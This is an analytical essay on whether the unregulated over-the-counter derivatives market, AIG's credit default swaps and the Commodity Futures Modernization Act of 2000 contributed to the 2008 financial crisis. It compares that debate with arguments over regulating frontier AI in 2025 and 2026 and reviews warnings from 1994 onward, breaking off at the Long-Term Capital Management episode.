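On Monday 15 September 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three big rating agencies downgraded AIG. The downgrades lowered the thresholds above which AIG had to post collateral, and Société Générale's demand alone rose from $4.3 billion to $9.8 billion. The next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. Total government assistance eventually reached $182 billion.

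According to the Oversight Panel, 125 of the roughly 44,000 contracts held by AIG's subsidiary drove the subsidiary's losses. AIG needed rescuing before defaults had caused it any losses on its swaps. The first such loss, of $15 million, came in the last quarter of 2008.

AIG's executives argued that the CDOs it had insured were "money good", meaning that they would pay in full, and that market prices were too low. McDonald and Paulson followed the CDOs after a vehicle set up by the New York Fed bought them. By October 2014, 59% of the ones they could trace had suffered write-downs, which came to 12% of the original face value. The executives were wrong about full payment, but they had some reason to call prices too low. By the end of September 2008, AIG had posted collateral worth 44% of the amount it was insuring, a much larger share than was later written down.

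### AIG's other problem

AIG was also losing money through securities lending, which did not involve derivatives. Its life insurance companies lent bonds to banks and took cash as collateral, and had to return the cash when the banks returned the bonds. Most lenders invest such cash cautiously, but at the end of 2007 AIG had 65% of it in securities whose value depended directly or indirectly on house prices and mortgage defaults.

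The loans usually lasted a month, so nervous banks could soon get their cash back. On 15 September AIG paid out $5.2 billion this way, while collateral demands on its swaps had risen by $8.6 billion since the previous Friday. The life insurers lost about $21 billion on securities lending in 2008. McDonald and Paulson calculate that without the rescue, eight of the eleven largest would have ended the year with negative regulatory capital.

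In a 2014 paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, Hester Peirce argued that the usual account of AIG overemphasises derivatives. She has a good case. An August 2008 list of six concerns about AIG, quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, began with investment losses, mainly from securities lending, followed by the swaps. State regulators supervised AIG's life insurers, but discovered the mortgage securities in the securities-lending programme only in mid-2007. Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke, however, said that AIG's difficulties "stemmed primarily" from collateral demands on its swaps.

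AIG's swaps and its securities lending made each other worse. The Oversight Panel said that worries about the swaps first drove the banks to ask for their cash back. New York's deputy insurance superintendent later testified that the life insurers would have stayed solvent if securities lending had been the only problem, partly because the parent company could have helped them. The Panel noted that this assumed the parent did not need the same money for its swaps. The swaps probably started the run, but a firm with AIG's lending programme and no swaps would still have been in serious trouble when mortgage securities collapsed.

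### Did the market grow because of the 2000 Act?

The notional amount of OTC derivatives worldwide rose about 30% a year, from $95.2 trillion in 2000 to a peak of $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Credit default swaps grew much faster, from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007, according to *Unregulated Derivatives Trading Fueled the Lending Frenzy* (Lincoln, 2012), a chapter for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

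The growth figures suggest that dealers did not need the Act to expand quickly, though it may have helped. The market grew by only about 9% a year from the end of 1998 to the end of 2000, while the legal doubts were unresolved, which gives some support to the idea that the Act caused the boom. But Lincoln also reports that the market tripled between 1994 and 1997, a rate of more than 40% a year, when the law was no clearer. The figures for the 1990s are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

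### Did AIG's protection feed the mortgage boom?

The growth of the OTC derivatives market did not by itself hurt anyone, but the derivatives could have spread harm in at least three ways. One was that a single seller had sold so much protection.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that credit default swaps "fueled the mortgage securitization pipeline", the process of turning home loans into securities. Investors bought more mortgage securities because they could insure them, so lenders could sell more bad loans.

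AIG's swaps probably fed the mortgage boom to some extent, but their part appears to have been limited. *Deregulation* (Born 2011), an article about the Inquiry Commission's findings, reports that firms issued $4 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $700 billion of mortgage-related CDOs between 2003 and 2007. AIG's swaps on risky mortgage securities came to $79 billion, equal to about a ninth of the CDOs and 2% of the mortgage-backed securities. Other firms sold protection too. But the boom evidently did not depend on AIG, which had largely stopped insuring new subprime deals by early 2006. The mortgages of 2006 and 2007 were especially likely to default, and Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which held large amounts of CDOs themselves, reported losses on them of about $18 billion and $17 billion for 2007.

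### What if AIG had defaulted?

If AIG had failed, the buyers of its swaps would also have lost money. They would have kept the collateral they already held, and McDonald and Paulson estimate that their direct losses on the CDO swaps, as of 16 September, would have been at most the $11.4 billion they were still owed. Six banks accounted for $10 billion of this. Société Générale would have been hit hardest, losing 7.6% of its shareholders' equity.

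Losses of that size would have been painful, but they would not have bankrupted any of the six. But the estimate leaves out what might have followed. If the banks had sold assets to restore their previous ratio of equity to assets, they would have had to sell about $312 billion during a panic. They would also have lost their protection while the CDOs were still losing value. AIG also had $20 billion of commercial paper outstanding, which is ordinary short-term borrowing. McDonald and Paulson do not estimate how an AIG failure would have affected the whole financial system.

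### Not knowing who owed what

OTC derivatives could also do harm because nobody outside a firm could see what it owed on them. An official deciding whether to let a bank fail had to guess which other firms would fail as a result.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that a month before Lehman's bankruptcy, the New York Fed was still trying to find out the exposures from Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. The Commission concluded that the "unseen and unknown" contracts between big firms had added to the panic and helped bring about the rescues.

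The aftermath of Lehman's failure suggests that ignorance about the swaps did more damage than the swaps themselves. Some estimates put the protection that other firms had sold on Lehman's debt at $400 billion, but the company that kept the industry's register found $72 billion. After gains and losses were offset, the sellers paid about $5.2 billion. Lehman had also cleared interest-rate swaps with a notional amount of about $9 trillion through LCH.Clearnet, a London clearing house, which closed them out within weeks and covered the cost from Lehman's own collateral.

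Ordinary debt did faster damage than derivatives. Lehman had about $5.7 billion of commercial paper outstanding, and its failure caused havoc among money market funds, which many people considered as safe as a bank account. Lehman's property holdings were also worth more than four times its equity. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that ordinary borrowing did most to magnify the losses at Lehman, the investment bank Bear Stearns, and the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That seems right about the losses, but it doesn't address the panic, and it is hard to measure how much calmer September 2008 would have been if officials had known who owed what.

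### Bets on other people's mortgages

The last route was the synthetic CDO. It holds credit default swaps on mortgage securities, whereas an ordinary CDO holds the securities themselves. Investors in a synthetic CDO are in effect selling protection on mortgages that someone else owns.

Suppose $100 million of bad mortgage bonds become worthless, and their owners lose the full amount. If investors had also bought four synthetic CDOs, each a $100 million bet on the same bonds, they would lose another $400 million. Without swaps, bets on this scale would require far more bad mortgages.

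Goldman Sachs alone created more than $70 billion of synthetic CDOs, according to Born. The Inquiry Commission found that these CDOs referenced some mortgage securities more than once. Lincoln reports that by 2008, buyers of protection who did not own the underlying debt held three to four times as many credit default swaps as buyers who did.

Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, three Republican members of the Inquiry Commission, replied that these bets are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side loses, the other side wins. That is true, but a hedge fund's winnings don't help a heavily indebted bank on the losing side, or the bank's lenders. The three members themselves wrote that some investors used synthetic CDOs "to amplify their housing bets". Synthetic CDOs explain why losses were larger than the bad loans alone would have caused, but they don't explain why lenders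 made those loans, because they provided no money to homebuyers.

### The Inquiry Commission splits

In January 2011, the Inquiry Commission's ten members produced what the R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank, describes as three separate reports.

The six members appointed by Democrats, including Born, approved the main report. They called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis" and said that OTC derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis. Born's experience was relevant, but the report supported her side of a dispute she had lost, so it isn't a neutral judgment of that dispute.

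The majority put most of the blame elsewhere, though. Their "prime example" of failure was the Federal Reserve, which had the power to set mortgage-lending standards and did not use it. They also blamed excessive borrowing, poor management and the rating agencies, and said that regulators already had "ample power in many arenas". These findings make it harder to treat the 2000 Act as the main cause, because regulators who did so little with the powers they had might also have done little with more.

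In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas listed ten essential causes, including cheap credit from abroad, a housing bubble, risky mortgages, and banks with too little capital and too much short-term debt. They thought the main report treated almost everything that went wrong as a cause. In *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services*, Thomas (2011) explained that each cause on their list had to be necessary, and that the ten together had to be enough to produce the crisis.

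They said an essential cause of the crisis was the fear that one firm's failure would bring down others, and they gave AIG's swaps as an example. But they said that derivatives unrelated to credit, which made up most of the market, "did not in any meaningful way cause or contribute to" the crisis. Holtz-Eakin told the House Financial Services Committee that only a handful of derivatives had been involved, which were complex mortgage securities and AIG's swaps. This is a fair objection to the claim that derivatives caused the crisis, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the exemption, which covered AIG's swaps as well as the harmless derivatives.

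They also pointed to Europe, where banks failed in at least ten countries, some with stricter regulation than the United States. They looked for causes common to Europe and the United States, because American rules can't explain the failure of a German bank. The European failures are strong evidence against any account in which the 2000 Act explains most of the crisis. But Europe had not regulated OTC derivatives either. Gary Gensler, a later chairman of the CFTC, said he knew of no major country that had done so directly in nearly 30 years. So the comparison can't show how a country with rules for swaps would have fared.

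Peter Wallison, the fourth Republican, dissented alone. He blamed the crisis on government policies that encouraged home ownership. PropertyCasualty360 (2011), an insurance news site, quotes him as writing that the inquiry "never uncovered evidence" that unregulated derivatives were a significant contributor. That claim goes too far, given the collateral demands that AIG could not meet. His main argument concerned Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were buying large amounts of risky mortgages. The majority answered that loans the two companies bought or guaranteed defaulted much less often than loans that other firms had turned into securities, and concluded that the two had contributed to the crisis without being a primary cause.

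### Stout's case against the Act

In *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011), the law professor Lynn Stout went much further than the majority and traced the crisis "first and foremost" to the 2000 Act.

Stout's argument is about courts more than regulators. For centuries, the law had discouraged purely speculative contracts on prices by treating them as wagers that courts would not enforce. Someone who bought protection on a bond she owned was hedging a real risk, but someone who didn't own the bond was gambling and might never collect. The 2000 Act removed this obstacle for OTC derivatives, which in Stout's view predictably led to a flood of speculation. In an earlier piece, *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (2009), she asked whether courts should go back to treating such contracts as unenforceable bets, which would need no new regulator.

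Stout also disputed the usual claim that speculation moves risk to those best able to bear it. When two traders bet because they disagree about the future, they create a risk that did not exist before. In *Risk, Speculation, and OTC Derivatives*, she suggested that such bets may have dominated the market by 2008.

Her theory fits synthetic CDOs well, since many people on both sides of them had no stake in the underlying mortgages. It fits AIG less well. The New York Fed bought the insured CDOs from AIG's counterparties, so many of the swaps protected securities that somebody owned, and the old rule did not apply to hedges. The legal risk before 2000 also did not stop swaps from becoming a $95 trillion market. The Act may well have encouraged more speculation, but that is far from enough to make it the chief cause of the crisis.

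*The Role of Derivatives in the Global Financial Crisis of 2008* (Somanathan, 2015) takes the more moderate view that the crisis had several causes and that derivatives were undoubtedly one of them.

### If the 1998 questions had become rules

If the 2000 Act had never passed, that alone would not have changed what AIG did. The 1993 exemption would have stayed in force, and AIG would still have had no duty to report its swaps or hold capital against them. Imposing those duties would have required new rules.

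If the CFTC had turned the ten topics of its 1998 release into rules by about 2000, even rules that applied only to new contracts would have come in time for AIG's swaps, because AIG first insured mortgage-related CDOs in 2003 or 2004. However, these swaps were based on securities, so the SEC might have had to write some of the rules.

| Topic in 1998 | Would a rule have reached AIG's CDO swaps? |
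|---|---|
| Eligible transactions | Probably not, because the parties negotiated the terms individually |
| Eligible participants | No, because AIG and large banks would have qualified under any likely definition |
| Clearing | No, because the CFTC was asking whether to allow clearing, and these CDOs were too hard to price |
| Trading systems | No, because the contracts were too specialised |
| Registration | Yes, but it would only have identified AIG as a dealer |
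| Capital | Yes, though the effect would have depended on the formula |
| Internal controls | Yes, but as guidelines |
| Sales practices | No, because the seller was the one who misjudged the risk |
| Recordkeeping | Yes |
| Reporting | Yes |

Reporting is the most promising of these. AIG's 2006 annual report disclosed $483.6 billion of credit default swaps without details, and AIG did not publicly reveal until August 2007 that some covered mortgage-related CDOs. A regulator with reports on each contract could have seen the one-sided bet by the end of 2005, when AIG still had its reputation and could have hedged or raised money more easily.

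But a poorly designed report could have been misleading. If AIG had reported only notional amounts by broad type, its $379 billion of fairly safe swaps with European banks would have looked far more alarming than the $78 billion of swaps that nearly destroyed it. A report would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission says that supervisors recognised years before the crash that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk, but "reacted weakly".

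A capital rule could have worked even if nobody had spotted the danger. Bank rules at the time typically required $80 million of capital against $1 billion of loans. Under such a rule, the invented insurer at the start of this section would have tied up $80 million to earn $1.2 million a year, a return of 1.5%, which few managers would have thought worthwhile. If the rule had required only a fifth as much capital because the bonds had a top rating, the return would have been 7.5%, and the business might have gone ahead. This weaker rule is quite plausible, since bank regulators did favour highly rated debt. The CFTC had also suggested in 1998 that capital rules might be unnecessary.

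A capital requirement would have worked mainly by discouraging AIG from selling so much protection. An 8% requirement would have made AIG hold about $6 billion against its CDO swaps, roughly half the collateral shortfall on 15 September 2008. AIG already had about $96 billion of equity at the end of 2007, but it lacked cash the following September.

Collateral might have mattered most, but the release had no separate heading for it. If every contract had required full collateral from the first day, AIG would have had to start paying as soon as prices fell in 2007, when it could still borrow. Its managers might also have thought harder about collateral demands before selling the swaps. But those demands drained AIG of cash, and stricter terms would have done so sooner.

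The Inquiry Commission suggested that if states had regulated credit default swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold reserves and could not have signed contracts that required it to post collateral, according to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011). The 2000 Act was one obstacle to such regulation. Another was that New York's insurance department had advised, six months before the Act, that a credit default swap was not insurance if the buyer did not have to prove a loss.

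None of the ten rules would have stopped lenders from making bad mortgages or Citigroup and Merrill Lynch from holding CDOs, nor would any have affected AIG's securities lending. Reports on swaps would have been useful the week Lehman failed, and allowing clearing earlier might have put more contracts in clearinghouses, where Lehman's cleared swaps were. Reports might also have shown how many bets were being made on the same mortgages through synthetic CDOs, but none of the rules would have limited the number.

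### How strong is the case?

It is well established that AIG sold more protection through credit default swaps than it had the cash to support, that no regulator required it to hold reserves against these swaps, and that the swaps were a major cause of its near-failure. It is also clear that synthetic CDOs increased losses at the firms that had taken on their credit risk, and that officials in September 2008 did not know enough about who owed what.

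Reporting and a reasonably strict capital rule would probably have made AIG's bet smaller or exposed it earlier, leaving taxpayers with a smaller rescue. The United States would probably still have had a serious financial crisis, because house prices would still have fallen, and American and European banks would still have owned too many mortgage securities, with too little capital and too much short-term debt.

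The main dispute is over how much the exemption contributed to the panic. Stout's claim that the 2000 Act was the leading cause is hard to reconcile with the failures in Europe and the losses on ordinary mortgage holdings. Wallison's claim that derivatives made no significant contribution is hard to reconcile with AIG. The exemption's actual contribution falls somewhere in the wide range between these claims, and its size depends largely on whether supervisors would have acted on better information. Their record with mortgage lending, where they had both warnings and legal powers, gives reason to doubt that they would have.

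## Would rules have driven innovation and business abroad?

Opponents of regulating swaps often warned about what the United States could lose. Summers made the case most fully in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, on 30 July 1998, at the hearing where Born opposed the Treasury's bill. He said that derivatives helped companies manage their risks and borrow more cheaply, and that the business could easily move elsewhere. One of his examples was the Eurodollar market, in which banks outside the United States take deposits in dollars. It developed in London around 1960, partly because American rules capped the interest that domestic banks could pay, and it stayed there after the caps were removed. Summers concluded that "early dominance of a fast-moving industry should not be ceded lightly".

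The SEC also warned that uncertainty and the fear of new costs "may stifle innovation and push transactions offshore". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1998), which supervises national banks, told a House panel that new rules might drive derivatives out of the country.

Critics also thought that a law written for grain would fit badly with swaps, whose tailored terms let customers adjust their risks more precisely. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets thought it was too soon to write rules for electronic swap trading systems. These systems were just starting to spread, and the group wanted them to grow "unburdened by a new anticipatory statutory structure" that might prove entirely wrong for them.

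The argument against rules contains three claims: that they would have held back useful innovation, moved business abroad, and fitted badly because they came too early. Each could be true without the others. A rule could fit badly, for instance, without driving any business abroad.

### What companies gained from derivatives

Derivatives seem to help the companies that use them, though it is unclear by how much. Allayannis and Weston (2001), in *The Use of Foreign Currency Derivatives and Firm Market Value*, studied 720 large American companies. Among those exposed to exchange rates, users of currency derivatives were worth about 5% more than non-users, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to hedge. Jin and Jorion (2006), in *Firm Value and Hedging*, studied 119 oil and gas producers and found that hedging made their share prices less sensitive to energy prices but did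 not make the companies worth more.

Weather derivatives, which pay out when a season is unusually warm or cold, allow a cleaner test. Dealers introduced them in 1997, giving energy companies a way to insure against mild winters. Pérez-González and Yun (2013), in *Risk Management and Firm Value*, found that the companies most exposed to the weather then gained in value and invested more. Summers had a point, because these useful products began as private contracts in a lightly regulated market.

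The benefits of swaps are separate from the benefits of leaving them unregulated. The years after 2010, when Congress brought most of the market under regulation, offer better evidence about the effect of regulation, and they show that the rules did not destroy the market. Worldwide trading in OTC interest-rate derivatives averaged $2.1 trillion a day in April 2010, according to *OTC interest rate derivatives turnover in April 2013* (2013), a survey by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. By April 2025 it had reached $7.9 trillion a day, according to BIS's *OTC interest rate derivatives turnover in April 2025* (2025).

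Summers said companies outside finance would suffer, and their trading did fall, from $221 billion a day in 2010 to $169 billion in 2013. The 2025 survey implies only about $180 billion. American rules may not be the reason. Most of the fall came before the main rules took effect, the figures cover the whole world, and low interest rates may have left companies with less to hedge. Still, it would be wrong to say that the rules cost these companies nothing.

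Some innovations were also not worth protecting. If a rule had discouraged synthetic CDOs, the economy would have lost very little.

### Was the business going to London?

Summers told the senators that derivatives business was "beginning to be shifted abroad". His evidence was conversations with people in the market and a few anecdotes, such as one about a software company that had reportedly chosen Britain because the American rules seemed unstable. Born (1998) called such claims "unsupported" in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*.

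London was well ahead before Born asked for public comment. The BIS surveys trading every three years, in April, and its 1998 survey covered the month before the CFTC's concept release. The table shows each country's share of worldwide trading in OTC interest-rate derivatives. Its figures come from the BIS's 2013 and 2025 surveys, *Trading of OTC interest rate derivatives increases to $2.7 trillion per day* and *OTC interest rate derivatives turnover in April 2019*.

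| April | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 36% | 17% |
| 2001 | 35% | 17% |
| 2004 | 42% | 24% |
| 2007 | 44% | 24% |
| 2010 | 47% | 24% |
| 2013 | 50% | 23% |
| 2016 | 39% | 41% |
| 2019 | 50% | 32% |
| 2022 | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 50% | 24% |

The United States had less derivatives business to lose than some of the rhetoric suggested. Anason reported in the trade newspaper American Banker in 1999 that opponents of Born's plan feared it could drive "the $80 trillion business" overseas. But $80 trillion was the worldwide total. Interest-rate contracts made up 72% of it, and American desks handled only about a sixth of the trading in those.

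The United States did not win business from London in the three years after the 2000 Act removed most of the legal doubt about over-the-counter derivatives. The American share rose from 17% to 24%, but the British share rose by just as much, while Germany's fell from 14% to 3%. This weakens an argument that defenders of the Act could make, that legal doubt had kept the business in London.

If the 2010 law had driven trading abroad, the 2016 survey should show it, because by then dealers had spent two years under a rule requiring them to trade many standard swaps on regulated platforms. Instead, the American share jumped to 41% and passed the British share. The rules don't deserve credit for this, because a country's share depends heavily on which currencies people are trading. *The changing shape of interest rate derivatives markets*, a BIS article (2016), reports that trading in dollar contracts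 had nearly doubled since 2013 while trading in euro contracts had halved, and that monetary policy was an important reason. Euro trading later surged, and by 2025 the American share had fallen back to 24%.

Looking at one currency at a time removes most of that problem. ISDA, the swap dealers' trade body, does this in *Reshaping the Global IRD Landscape* (2025). Contrary to what Summers feared, American desks' share of trading in dollar contracts rose steadily from 2019, reaching 71% in 2025, while Britain's share fell from 33% to 18%.

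Some business did leave, however. In *Centralized trading, transparency and interest rate swap market liquidity*, a Bank of England working paper, Benos, Payne and Vasios used records of individual trades to study the platform rule. They found that the rule split the market, as dealers moved much of their trading with one another in euro swaps from the United States to Europe, where they could avoid it.

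Customers, meanwhile, benefited. The published version, *Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (2018), reports that liquidity, meaning how cheaply and easily people can trade, improved by 12% to 19% for the swaps that moved most fully onto platforms, mainly because dealers competed harder. The working paper puts the savings for users of dollar swaps at $3 million to $4 million a day, or roughly $750 million to $1 billion over a year of 250 trading days. The researchers suspect that the dealers who moved their euro trading did so to protect their market power, in which case the business the United States lost depended on customers paying too much.

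In an article for the policy website VoxEU, the researchers predicted that the split would shrink or disappear once Europe had similar rules. Europe introduced its own platform rule in 2018. The threat to move abroad is strongest when a country regulates alone, as the United States would have in 1998.

Moving a trade abroad doesn't move all of its risk. The BIS counts trades by the location of the sales desk, so trades made by a New York bank's London office count as British even though the bank's American owners and lenders bear the losses. AIG's subsidiary ran much of its swaps business from London, but American taxpayers paid for AIG's rescue.

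### Rules that come too soon

The claim that early rules fit badly has held up best. The exchange-trading rule cast doubt on swaps, and the CFTC's exemptions then ruled out clearing them. Because of that restriction, the London Clearing House was asking the CFTC by 1998 for permission to clear swaps. The clearing house was a forerunner of the company that later closed out Lehman's swaps smoothly.

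The obvious remedy was to change the rule, and the CFTC was asking the public whether to do so. Born warned that the Treasury's bill might stop the CFTC from acting on the London request. A freeze on new rules also prevents regulators from correcting mistakes in the old ones. The 2000 Act eventually allowed clearing, but it also took away the CFTC's power to adjust its treatment of financial swaps as the market changed.

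The Working Group's phrase "anticipatory statutory structure" referred only to electronic trading systems, not to swaps in general. Those systems were new, but by the group's own account the OTC market had been growing rapidly for two decades. The group also said rules for electronic systems might become necessary if people began to rely on prices from those systems to set other prices. Setting a condition like this in advance is a sensible way to handle a young market, as long as somebody has the duty to check whether it has been met and the power to act.

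Ten banking and trading groups asked for more in a 1999 memo, FX Committee's *Recommendations for Reform of the Commodity Exchange Act*. It urged Congress to impose costly rules only after deciding that gentler means, "including market discipline", had not worked. Under that test, a market's age would not matter, because Congress could not impose costly rules on it until something had gone wrong.

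One advantage of waiting was that by 2014 regulators were writing a platform rule for a market they could observe, and the rule worked fairly well. But customers had probably been overpaying for years by then.

### The same argument about AI

American officials and advisers made a very similar case about AI in 2025 and 2026. Sinha's critical account of the policy, *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* (2025), describes a speech in Paris in February 2025 in which Vice President JD Vance attacked the compliance burden that European technology law placed on American companies. That July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

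A year later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised President Trump, called it "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The same article reports that the administration was itself considering an independent regulator to vet AI models for safety.

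### What AI rules cost

Published estimates of compliance costs vary enormously. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the requirements of its proposed AI Act, now the European Union's main AI law, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. Mueller (2021) warned in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a paper for a think tank critical of the law, that a small business could pay up to €400,000. Most of the gap comes from the cost of setting up a full quality-management system, which some companies already have. Both estimates predate the final law and concern uses such as hiring software, so neither is much help in estimating compliance costs for frontier AI.

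Delay would probably cost a frontier developer much more than paperwork. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company employs 100 compliance staff at $500,000 each, or $50 million a year, and expects a new model to bring in $500 million a month. A rule that delays the model by one month would postpone ten times as much revenue as the company spends on compliance staff in a year.

Such delays have happened in the absence of settled rules. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily. OpenAI significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, and Claims Journal reports that Silicon Valley leaders complained that they were ad hoc. Swap dealers made a similar complaint in 1998, but they wanted an exemption to give them certainty. A predictable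 rule might well burden AI companies less than ad hoc intervention when a particular model alarms the government.

Europe provides some evidence that rules can delay products or keep them from users. Apple launched its AI features on iPhones in America in October 2024 and in Europe about five months later. Starting in 2024, Meta withheld some of its models from Europe, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. But Apple blamed competition law, and Meta's dispute with regulators was mainly over privacy, so neither case shows much about safety rules for frontier models.

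Neither company moved its laboratories, either. In 1998 people feared that business would move abroad, which is quite different from withholding a product. Two dealers who disliked an American rule could trade euro swaps with each other in London and lose nothing. An AI company that wants American customers cannot escape an American rule by moving its researchers, if the rule covers everyone who sells in the country. The claim that rules drive business abroad is therefore weaker for AI than it was for swaps, at least when it is about companies relocating.

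The claim about timing is stronger for AI, because AI changes faster than derivatives did. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their uses and had almost nothing on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add duties for such models to a bill that was already well advanced. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Anyone who writes detailed AI rules now should expect to get some wrong. As with clearing, this is a better reason to let an agency revise the rules than to have none.

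### Rivalry with China

The dates weaken Sacks's explanation of Kimi K3. The export controls on Anthropic came in June 2026, and Moonshot released the model on 17 July. Companies take months to develop such models, so a few weeks of American controls can explain very little of Moonshot's progress.

China also has approval rules. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. The assessment is largely about political content, and the measures do not cover research that stays inside a company. Chinese developers may therefore face fewer checks for dangerous capabilities than an American safety law would impose. But they have closed much of the gap with American developers while needing approval for public services, so it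 seems unlikely that an approval requirement alone would make a country fall behind.

The more serious argument is military. If swaps trading had moved to London, the United States would have lost jobs, tax revenue and some influence to an ally. American officials could negotiate with British regulators, and after 2008 the two countries adopted broadly similar rules. A comparable agreement with China would be much harder to reach and to verify. AI models that are good at hacking are also useful to armed forces and spies, so falling behind could make a country less secure as well as poorer. Even a small chance of that is a reason to be careful with rules that slow developers down. The history of derivatives is no help in judging this risk, because nobody in 1998 thought London's swap dealers were a threat to national security.

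The strength of the argument depends on the rule. If the American lead is only a few months, a long wait for approval could use up much of it. A duty to report serious incidents would take hardly any time, and a duty to protect models from theft would help preserve the lead. In June 2026, the Trump administration itself blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. If a model is dangerous enough to keep from foreigners, the government has good reason to check how well its developer protects it from theft.

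## What warnings came before 2008, and how much evidence was enough to act?

Officials had 14 years of warnings about OTC derivatives before AIG needed a rescue. Some warnings were about dealers who misled their customers and others were about danger to the whole financial system, and evidence of one problem wasn't always evidence of the other.

### The 1994 warning

The earliest of these warnings was also one of the most accurate. In a report to Congress that May, GAO (1994) found that 15 large American dealers had extensive ties to one another and to their customers. It warned that if one dealer failed or suddenly stopped trading, the others could get into trouble, including banks with insured deposits. GAO thought that the government would probably step in if the whole system was at risk, and that taxpayers might have to pay.

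Supervision depended on who owned the dealer. Bank regulators examined banks' derivatives business and required the banks to hold capital against it. Securities firms' derivatives affiliates had no such capital requirement and no regular examinations, though they had to file some information. Insurers' affiliates, such as AIG Financial Products, had limited state regulation and no federal oversight.

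GAO had mostly found gaps in supervision rather than disasters, but it could cite one close call. In late 1993 the American subsidiary of a German commodities firm lost heavily on oil derivatives, and resolving the crisis reportedly required about $2 billion and the involvement of more than 120 banks.

In *Financial Derivatives* (1994), GAO urged Congress to require federal regulation of every major derivatives dealer. GAO's web page for the report lists this recommendation as "Not Implemented". There, GAO explains that voluntary action by six securities firms, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had removed the urgency. The absence of a catastrophe is a poor reason to drop a proposal meant to prevent one, though this is an auditor's note and may not reflect what members of Congress were thinking.

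GAO also wanted regulators to keep a central set of records, including how much each big dealer depended on particular counterparties. The agencies replied that they already shared information informally when they needed it, and that a central store would be too expensive. In August 2008 the New York Fed was still trying to work out the exposures from Lehman's derivatives.

### Customers' losses

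In April 1994 the household goods maker Procter & Gamble announced a pre-tax loss of $157 million on two swaps with Bankers Trust. The swaps saved the company money while interest rates stayed low, but when rates rose sharply that year, its payments rose much faster. Procter & Gamble sued, accusing the bank of misleading it. They settled in 1996, and the company paid only a fraction of what the bank had claimed.

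Orange County, California, went bankrupt in December 1994 after its investment fund lost about $1.6 billion. The swap exemption had little to do with the loss, though people often call it a derivatives disaster. The county's treasurer had borrowed heavily to buy bonds, including structured notes, which pay interest according to a formula and can pay less when rates rise. Structured notes are usually securities, so federal securities law already covered them.

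GAO's *OTC Derivatives* (1997) tried to find out how common such disputes were. About 1,800 American organisations answered its survey. GAO estimated that about 10% of organisations used simple OTC derivatives and 2% used complex ones. Only 2% of those using the simple kind were dissatisfied with their dealers' sales practices, compared with 13% of those using structured notes.

While working on the report, GAO also built a database of 360 losses. In a letter that December, GAO explained that the database covered mortgage-backed securities and structured notes as well as swaps. The count shows that losses were not rare, but not how many of them a rule on swaps would have prevented.

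These findings gave Congress little reason to regulate the whole market. Most users were satisfied, and disputes were few, though often expensive. GAO warned that this could change if dealers began selling complex products to less sophisticated customers. But the President's Working Group had no formal way to notice such a change, because its agencies did not routinely collect figures on disputes or on who was buying which products.

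### Long-Term Capital Management

The 1998 warning concerned the whole financial system. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people that faces few limits on borrowing. Its partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve.

Many of the fund's trades were bets that two similar prices would move closer together. Suppose two bonds are almost alike, but one is slightly cheaper because it is harder to sell. The fund buys the cheap bond, borrows the expensive one and sells it, and profits if the gap closes. It doesn't matter much whether bond prices overall rise or fall. The profit per bond is tiny, so the fund has to trade on an enormous scale, mostly with borrowed money.

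According to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group, Long-Term Capital Management returned about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996, and a little under 20% in 1997. It then gave $2.7 billion back to investors, leaving $4.8 billion of capital, but apparently did not shrink its bets. At the end of 1997 it had $129 billion in assets, about 28 times its capital. At that ratio, a 3.6% loss on the assets would wipe out the fund if nothing offset it.

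The fund also held derivatives with a notional amount of about $1.4 trillion at the end of August 1998, including more than $750 billion of swaps and more than $500 billion of futures. These amounts were extraordinary for a single fund, although notional amounts exaggerate the danger.

On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors worldwide sold whatever was risky or hard to sell and bought the safest bonds. The gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow instead widened in many markets at once. The fund had spread its money across countries, but it was making much the same bet in all of them.

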